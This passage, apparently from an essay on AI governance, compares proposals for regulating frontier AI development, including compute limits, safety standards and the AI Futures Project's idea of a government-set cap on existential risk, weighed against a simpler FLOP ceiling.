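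Leicht would start with limits on inputs such as compute, then add safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and speed limits on progress. The AI Futures Project also ends with a more ambitious limit than one on compute, a cap on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's operations, and the government would set a maximum, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The project considers this the best regime if officials run it well, because a company could move faster by becoming safer. It also admits that 1% is an enormous risk to permit, and that a government could use such subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. A FLOP ceiling is much cruder, but it is the same for every company.
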